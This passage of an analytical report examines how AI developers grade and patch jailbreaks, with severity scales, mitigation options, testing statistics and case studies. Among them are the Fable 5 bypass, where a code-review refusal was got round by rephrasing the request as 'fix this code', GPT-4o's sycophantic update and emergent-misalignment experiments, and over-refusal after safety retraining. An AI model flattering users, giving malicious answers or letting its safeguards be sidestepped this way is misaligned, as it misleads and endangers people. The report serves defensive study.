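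The scale is a way of estimating *h* in the inequality. It doesn't cover *q*<sub>0</sub>, *L* or *d*, so two jailbreaks at the same level can call for different decisions if one has a simple fix and the other needs a change that could break half the product. The lack of a quick mitigation may move a jailbreak up the scale, but it also means that a hurried fix would have a low *e* and be less worth shipping. The developer might do better to restrict access until it has a fix that works.

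The level of harm can also change while the tests are running. Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that does 2 units of harm a day, and the developer sensibly starts its five days of tests. On the second evening, somebody posts the prompt on a forum, and the harm rises to 20 units a day. Waiting for the remaining three days of tests would now add 20 × 0.8 × 3 = 48 units of harm, while skipping them would add at most 26, so the developer should ship the patch immediately.

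Even if a confidential technique doesn't leak, other people may soon discover it on their own. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works across many different requests, within six hours of testing. Few attackers are as skilled as the institute's staff, but six hours is short compared with most test schedules.

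Anthropic promised immediate preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, which presumably include CJS-4. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should help it confirm severity sooner. Acting immediately seems right for the worst cases. If a flaw does 300 units of harm a day, even a fix that stops a tenth of it prevents 150 units over five days, far more than the 26 units at risk in the invented example. The decision is closest at the middle severity levels, for which Anthropic's announcement sets no response times.

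### Later and rival scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to Anthropic's criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all members of the Forum, so its system is more likely to become the common standard than one company's draft.

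Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two software security systems besides CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability soon, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization uses a few questions to reach a recommended action. Software security therefore has separate tools for severity, likelihood and response. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood into one level, which makes it quicker to use but doesn't show whether a flaw is rated highly because it is severe or because it is widely known.

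The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a proposal a few days before Anthropic's that also has four axes. Three of them largely overlap with Anthropic's: universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the extracted material is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although a jailbreak that lasts through hours of independent work probably does more damage than one that yields a single bad answer.

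The larger difference is that, under the CNAS proposal, the government would grade the flaw. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response based on the result, ranging from a patch to identity checks or a complete shutdown of public access.

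### Who should grade the flaw

People can disagree widely about how serious a flaw is, as they did over the one behind the US government's restrictions on Fable 5. According to CNAS, the administration relied on a jailbreak report from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, sided with Anthropic. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes her account of what the researchers did. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues, so they asked it to "fix this code", which is what programmers normally use such a model for. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

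On the CJS scale this flaw would probably score zero or close to it for capability gain, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic published the scale just after the dispute and had an obvious interest in that outcome. The rule is defensible, because fixing a flaw in one model prevents little harm if attackers can use another. But if the same jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company could use the other four as an excuse to call its own flaw minor.

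In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in general to companies grading the severity of their own models' jailbreaks. They argue that the grading rubrics are often secret and vary between companies. They add that companies have reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing and because a written record of a known danger could help plaintiffs in a later lawsuit. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity and set the timetable for repairs themselves.

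A severity scale helps only if someone reads the report, and some reports apparently never reach the grading stage. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't show how often that happens.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They also want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. A company could override the assessor only if its leadership signed off, and the override would appear in published statistics. For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would collect reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company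 at once. They base this idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988.

The main argument for letting developers grade flaws in their own models is speed. The developer has the model, the logs and the staff to reproduce an attack, and if the fix has to wait for an outside body's grade, each day of waiting adds a loss of *h* × *e*. Governments can also get the grade wrong, as Moussouris and others think happened with Fable 5. The floor rule offers little protection against developers grading too low, because they still choose the four scores that determine the floor.

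An independent appeal need not delay the response to a flaw, because the developer could grade the flaw within hours and act on that grade before the assessor reviews it. This works well if the grade was too high, since the developer can withdraw an unnecessary fix. But people remain exposed until a grade that was too low is corrected, so appeals against low grades need a short deadline.

The developer would also have to decide in advance who can approve a release without the full tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority, numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

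Developers now have reason to understate how severe a flaw is. An emergency channel would tempt teams that are behind schedule to overstate it, if a high grade let them skip a week of tests. An assessor could not tell from the severity score alone whether skipping the tests was justified. The developer would also have to share its estimates of how likely the fix was to be defective and how soon it expected to notice a defect.

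## Choosing what to change: instructions, classifiers, access or the model itself

Once a developer decides that a flaw can't wait for full testing, it has to choose which part of the system to change. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed options in five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They expected developers to combine them. For example, a company could filter dangerous answers for everyone and ban the accounts that had been asking for them. They included retraining as a way to restrict a capability, but did not list editing the system prompt, which OpenAI has since used as a stopgap at least twice.

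Developers rarely publish how long each change takes, so most times in the table are rough estimates. The table lists changes from quickest to slowest, except for withdrawal, which takes only hours but comes last because users lose the most from it.

| Change | Time needed | What it covers | Usual side effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Behaviour that instructions can influence, though attackers can often get past them | The model avoids a whole topic | Restore the old text |
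| Move a classifier's threshold | Minutes to hours | Requests the classifier already finds somewhat suspicious | More false positives on every topic it checks | Restore the old setting |
| Send requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing exists | Dangers that depend on the stronger model's abilities | Worse answers | Send the requests back |
| Remove a feature | Hours to days | Harm that depends on the feature | Breaks work that relied on it | Switch it on again |
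| Limit access | Hours to days | Misuse that needs many requests or comes from known accounts | Interrupts legitimate users | Lift the limit |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The reported technique and close variants | More false positives on similar requests | Reinstall the old classifier |
| Retrain the weights | Days to months | Potentially every use of the model | Changes in unrelated behaviour | Return to the old weights |
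| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everything | Users lose the service | Restore access |

### Quick changes around the model

An edit to the system prompt can take effect almost at once, but it is weak against people trying to get around it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a short safety instruction on three small models that they had made too willing to comply. The instruction cut the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from about 70% to between 28% and 57%. Every attack that used jailbreak techniques succeeded, with or without the instruction. A longer instruction aimed at one specific flaw might do better.

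Prompt edits are suitable for fixing harmless faults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins and gremlins when employees tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them and published a command that starts Codex without it. The command works because Codex keeps a copy of the instructions on the user's machine. Any user who wanted to could remove a safety fix stored there.

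Changing a classifier's threshold is about as quick. The classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks those that score above the threshold. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them use a new jailbreak. At the current threshold, the classifier blocks 30 of those 100, along with 2,000 harmless requests. At a stricter threshold, it blocks 80, along with 20,000 harmless requests. The change stops 50 more attacks a day but also blocks 18,000 more harmless requests. If the classifier scores the jailbreak like an ordinary request, no usable threshold will catch it, and the developer has to retrain the classifier.

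Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes false positives less harmful, because users with harmless requests still get an answer. This makes sense only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. A weaker model is unlikely to give safer answers about drug doses, for instance, and may well give worse ones.

Removing a feature works when the harm depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest cutting off a model's access to the web or to other software, or stopping it from setting its own sub-goals. In March 2026 OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions fell, but they rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, because the tendency was by then in the model itself.

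Limits on access work best against misuse that requires many prompts. A cap of 50 prompts an hour would hamper a disinformation campaign that needs thousands of messages, but someone seeking instructions for a nerve agent may need only one good answer. Banning particular accounts is more precise, though a banned user can often open a new account.

### The emergency classifier for Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers soon found the bypass that led to the suspension. The bypass got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

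According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the order was a restriction on particular users. It became a withdrawal only because Anthropic could not check nationality, and so could not keep Fable 5 running for Americans alone. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

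Anthropic apparently did not expect the classifier it trained over the next two weeks to prevent much harm. It had given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any model it had launched before, and it believed the Amazon technique gave access only to the kind of routine defensive work that the safeguards block out of caution.

The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest, Anthropic said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocked users may have received much the same answer. Programmers had more harmless requests blocked, and the main benefit was probably that the service came back.

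The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* confirms that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. Retraining and releasing a classifier can therefore take weeks after a problem is reported, at least when a government has to approve the result.

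### Whether the flaw justified withdrawing the model

Companies have withdrawn models quickly before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Few people depended on either model yet. O'Brien and colleagues, who mention both cases, worried that companies would hesitate more once their models were part of many other products. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, but Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

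Anthropic objected to the order on the day it arrived. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the company, two governments' testers and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

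The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but in the statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he did not explain why they had judged the flaw so serious.

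The known facts still support a reasonable case for withdrawal. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and researchers had found a way past them within three days. On June 12 nobody outside Anthropic had had much time to test what the technique could unlock. If it had unlocked the model's full abilities, each day the model stayed online could have led to great damage.

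O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario where full withdrawal is the right choice. Attackers find new ways past a model's filters faster than the company can close them, and the model starts explaining how to make airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Fable 5 was far from that situation because testers knew of no universal jailbreak and Anthropic had time to close the one reported gap.

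The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of how dangerous the flaw was, although most of it comes from Anthropic. By June 30 the company had tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. The order was also poorly suited to the flaw, because an American could use the bypass as easily as a foreigner. A suspension of a few days, long enough for CAISI to run the same comparison, would have been easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

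### A learned prefix as a software-style patch

Arif and colleagues designed safety policy patching to work more reliably than an instruction without changing the model's weights. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A policy patch adds 50 more of these lists, which don't correspond to actual words, in front of every input. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 adjustable values, equal to about 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

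Training needs a second, safer model to imitate. In the first stage, the developer adjusts the patch until the original model tends to reproduce the safer model's answers, while the original weights stay fixed. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the original. For each pair, training tries to increase

*r* = log(*s*<sub>patched</sub> / *s*<sub>original</sub>) − log(*u*<sub>patched</sub> / *u*<sub>original</sub>),

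where *s* is the probability that the model gives the safe answer and *u* the probability that it gives the unsafe one. If the patch doubles *s* and halves *u*, then *r* = log 2 − log ½ = log 4, or about 1.39. In the experiments, the first stage alone kept the text fluent but made it only slightly safer, and the second stage alone made it safer but much less fluent.

With a patch, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from the three overcompliant models fell from about 70% to zero. The patched models also resisted all the jailbreaks that had defeated the plain instruction. In a separate test on toxic language, a patch cut the share of prompts that led Llama-2-7B to give at least one toxic answer from 92.5% to 18.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only slightly, from 45.7% to 45.1%. Other experiments in the same paper put the patched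 model's toxic rate at 12.5% and 43%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, lost more accuracy with its patch, falling from 49.4% to 44.0% on MMLU and from 66% to 52% on computer security questions.

The patch took about 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with roughly 96 hours to train the safer model, and the developer can undo it by removing the prefix. Arif and colleagues present the patch as a way to respond to a new jailbreak within hours. The comparison assumes that a safer model already exists, and a developer whose models all share a new flaw may not have one. The developer might be able to use a model from another family instead, since Llama-2-7B did even better when its patch imitated models from other families.

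Arif and colleagues did not measure how often the patched models refused harmless requests, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. A model that refused everything would also score zero on the tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

Patches also interfere with one another. Arif and colleagues trained a patch against toxic language, which left a toxic rate of 43%. When they trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. When they instead left the first patch unchanged and added a separate one for bias, it rose to 83%. After a third fix, for harmful requests, it reached 85% with a single patch and 93% with separate ones. Averaging the patches removed almost all the benefit. Windows hotfixes accumulated within a branch, but a developer that issued three of these patches in a row could find that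 the first flaw had almost fully returned.

Another method, activation steering, also leaves the weights alone. It changes the numbers a model computes while processing a request, for example by pushing them in a direction associated with refusal. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested how such patches affect requests that resemble the repaired jailbreak. In two cases, the MMLU score fell by only 0.07 and 0.52 points, but the share of similar harmless requests that the model answered fell by 26.3 and 22.0 points.

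### Why retraining the weights is the riskiest choice

Retraining the weights can fix a flaw at its source, but every conversation uses the same weights. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ran an experiment close to what a developer might do in an emergency. They tried 5,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama-3-8B, running each one 64 times, and kept the prompts that worked some of the time. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples that each paired one of those prompts with a safe answer the model itself had given. In a second version, they alternated these examples with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

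| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2–3% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5–8% | 30–51% | 14–17% |

Training the model on ordinary harmless prompts instead hardly changed its refusals of plain prompts, so the jailbreak examples had caused the increase. Suppose a service with these rates received 1,000 jailbreak attempts and a million plain harmless requests a day. Training on jailbreaks alone would make it stop about 90 more attacks and refuse roughly 300,000 more harmless requests each day. Adding the lookalikes reduces the damage, but they have to be collected while attackers can still exploit the flaw. Side effects this large would make a restricted channel attractive.

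Retraining can also weaken safeguards on other topics. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained Mistral-7B to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, as a developer might after complaints about false positives. Its refusal score on cybersecurity fell from 67 to 6, as intended, but its general safety score also fell, from 94 to 64. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by only 0.3 points, so that test would not have revealed the problem. Qwen-7B, another small model, lost only 7 points on general safety. Mixing in examples from the affected topics restored many of the lost refusals in their experiments, but usually not all.

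Even training on harmless material can have this effect. *RefusalGuard* reports that fine-tuning two small models on school mathematics problems substantially weakened their safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. (*RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a training method that avoids most of the loss.)

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks where every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before fine-tuning. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband.

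The experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior well beyond that task. It doesn't suggest that ordinary safety training makes models malicious, because no safety team would knowingly train a model on sabotaged code, and the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code. The effect also disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, say for teaching, even though the code was the same. The model apparently learned from the intention implied by the answers, which a reviewer who checks only the content of the training data could miss.

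Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity, a kind of persona, that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. If blocking the pattern works on frontier models, it could make retraining safer, but it addresses only this one side effect.

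Mentions of goblins spread in the same way in a commercial product. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. The company applied the reward only when that personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the model needed the instruction in Codex.

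Some evidence suggests that careful changes to the weights can be precise. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method for repairing single failures in models that write code. On average, a repair lowered a text-similarity score for unrelated code by 0.14% and 2.03% on two large models, and by 4.11% on a small one. Gupta and colleagues likewise saw refusals rise more in a 3-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that frontier models, which are far larger, might tolerate repairs better. But Betley and colleagues found that broad misalignment was almost absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more recent model than GPT-4o.

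Retraining may not remove the danger permanently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a small amount of further training can restore knowledge a developer has tried to erase, and that a model may infer it again from related facts. It reports that developers rely more on safeguards they can add after deployment, because those are easier to implement and assess reliably.

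## Testing a fix in hours, and what even the full tests miss

A developer has to test an emergency fix in whatever time the emergency allows. For Windows, "tested" had a fairly definite meaning. *Sustained Engineering Deliverables* (Cherry, 2003) gives the standard for a hotfix as "limited testing to ensure fix addresses the problem". General updates got much more testing. In December 2018 Microsoft described a "depth" pass, which concentrated automated and manual tests on the changed code, and a monthly pass, which ran broad regression suites on tens of thousands of different PCs and servers. Invited companies then tried the security fixes in their own labs. Microsoft withheld those fixes from its much larger group of volunteer testers because attackers could have used the fixes to work out the vulnerabilities.

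An AI developer can test in the same order, starting with the flaw and checking everything else afterwards. But a Windows engineer who has changed the printing code knows roughly where to look for damage, while an AI developer has less to go on. Retraining changes weights that are used in every conversation, and a new line in the system prompt becomes part of the input for every answer. A model's answers to the same request also vary. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave Claude models identical prompts several times in *Test Before You Deploy*, and some prompts produced an answer that passed every check in one run and an answer that failed in another.

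### How OpenAI tested an ordinary update

OpenAI's May 2025 account of how it tests routine changes to a model is the fullest any company has made public. Its automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, cover mathematics, coding and personality. Experts also try the model in hands-on sessions, known internally as "vibe checks", to judge whether it behaves as OpenAI's published rules describe.

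Safety evaluations mostly measure whether a malicious user could get the model to cause direct harm. They also cover its answers in high-stakes conversations, for example about suicide. For frontier models, OpenAI also tests for severe dangers such as bioweapons and does red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. In the final A/B test, the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

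Not all of these results could stop a launch in 2025. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mostly to track progress. The company has since added to the process, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes alignment tests and close monitoring while a model is in internal use.

### The update that passed its tests

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

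The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and were not specifically checking for sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy either, although it had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the update despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

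ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the update, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, then quickly released the change to the system prompt on Sunday night.

*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the leaked wording of the prompt before and after the change. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the original system message had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and that the new prompt was only a workaround until the rollback. A company that believed McLaughlin's explanation might have changed only the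 prompt and left the faulty weights in place.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give more weight to its experts' impressions. The expert sessions were the only part of this process that picked up any sign of the fault, but a developer in a hurry may be inclined to drop them because they take up people's time.

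### One line about the length of answers

Anthropic had a similar experience a year later. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the line went out with the model on April 16, 2026.

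Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The company removed the line on April 20, four days after releasing it.

The investigation also traced complaints to two earlier changes. On March 4 Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence, but users disliked the trade-off, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

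That bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. Users saw what looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. A developer with two channels would create such differences on purpose, so it would need to record which version produced each answer.

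Anthropic announced several new controls:

- Staff will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes that might make the model less intelligent will get a wider set of tests, a "soak" period in which problems have time to appear, and a gradual rollout.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
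- More employees will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- An improved AI code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried this on the March 26 change, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quoted a user who thought it deceptive to change the system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older one. The complaint has some merit, since a score measures the model together with the prompt used in the test.

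Neither OpenAI's update nor Anthropic's line about length was a safety fix, and neither company was rushing to stop a harm, so the two cases are little evidence of how often hurried safety fixes fail. But they show that *q*<sub>1</sub>, the chance that a fully tested change is defective, is well above zero. They also suggest that the range of the tests matters more than their duration, since the line about length passed weeks of narrow tests and failed a broader one. A developer with six hours would do better to run many kinds of test briefly than to repeat one kind thousands of times.

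### How many trials a short test needs

The number of trials still limits what a test can show. Suppose a fix fails on a fraction *p* of requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table's last column shows how many failures could remain each day if the service received a million such requests a day.

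| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The overnight classifier in the earlier invented example blocked all 200 test prompts. At best, that result shows a failure rate below 1.5%, and only for English prompts like those tested. Software can run 30,000 trials quickly, but an expert would need 500 hours to judge the answers at a minute each. In practice, another model has to do most of the grading, and it makes mistakes too.

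Measuring a small rise in false positives takes almost as many trials. Suppose the old safeguards block 0.5% of harmless requests and the developer wants to know whether the fix raises this to 0.7%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 2,000 more wrongly blocked. If separate groups of requests go to the old and new versions, the number needed in each group is about

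*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.005 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.007. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). The test needs roughly 23,400 requests per group. Detecting a jump from 0.5% to 5% would take only about 200 per group.

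The developer needs fewer requests if it sends the same ones to both versions and counts those that get a different result. If the fix only adds blocks and never removes any, six newly blocked requests are enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. If the fix raises the share of requests blocked by 0.2 percentage points, testing about 4,000 requests gives an 80% chance of finding at least six. The developer can do this within hours, without giving the fix to anyone outside the company.

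The same formula helps explain how a 3% drop in coding quality can go unnoticed. Suppose Claude Code had solved 70% of a set of tasks (an invented figure) and the new line cut that to 67%. Reliably detecting the difference would take a separate group of about 3,800 tasks for each version, far more than a short test of long programming jobs could include.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size before a comparison, based on the smallest difference that would matter. It also warns that in a large sample even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. This is another reason to set the limit on extra blocks in advance, since otherwise a trivial increase found in a large test could delay the fix.

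### Why attackers' prompts are not random trials

The bound of 3/*n* assumes that test requests resemble the ones the model will receive, and that each is an independent draw. But attackers change a prompt that fails and try again, and when one succeeds they reuse it and may share it. If a fix leaves a gap that only one in a million randomly worded prompts would hit, a test with 30,000 such prompts would miss it 97% of the time. A patient attacker who learns from each refusal might find it in an afternoon, and from then on almost every attempt could succeed.

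The number of users makes rare failures likely even without clever attackers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on another try, so they estimate, for each prompt, the chance that a single try gets a harmful answer. They then measure how the highest of these chances grows as they add prompts, and extend the trend to the size of a real deployment.

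In an invented example of the pattern they found, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The highest chance would be about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or one in 460, among 10,000 prompts, and about one in 60 among 100,000. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

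In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts made from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful phrase or keyword, which is quick to compute but only approximates a useful answer. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt. The method could still improve a hurried test, because it distinguishes a fix that makes the model refuse firmly from one that makes it refuse most of the time.

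Red teaming covers adaptive attackers better, since the testers adapt too, but they don't behave quite like real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer that patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A real attacker with a working jailbreak might benefit from only a few answers before the next patch, because they would spend most of the day on other parts of their plan. A tester could submit many prepared requests at once, which would make daily patching look less effective than it is. The safety case therefore has the developer patch during the test every 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first.

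Speed cannot make up for a poor fix when a single answer could cause a disaster. *Rapid Response* (2024), which studies how to block a jailbreak after seeing a few examples of it, concludes that the approach suits failures that each do little harm. The methods it compares also performed differently on prompts close to the examples than on more distant ones, so a developer who tests only close variants could pick the wrong fix.

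### What updates break

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open models and counted "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

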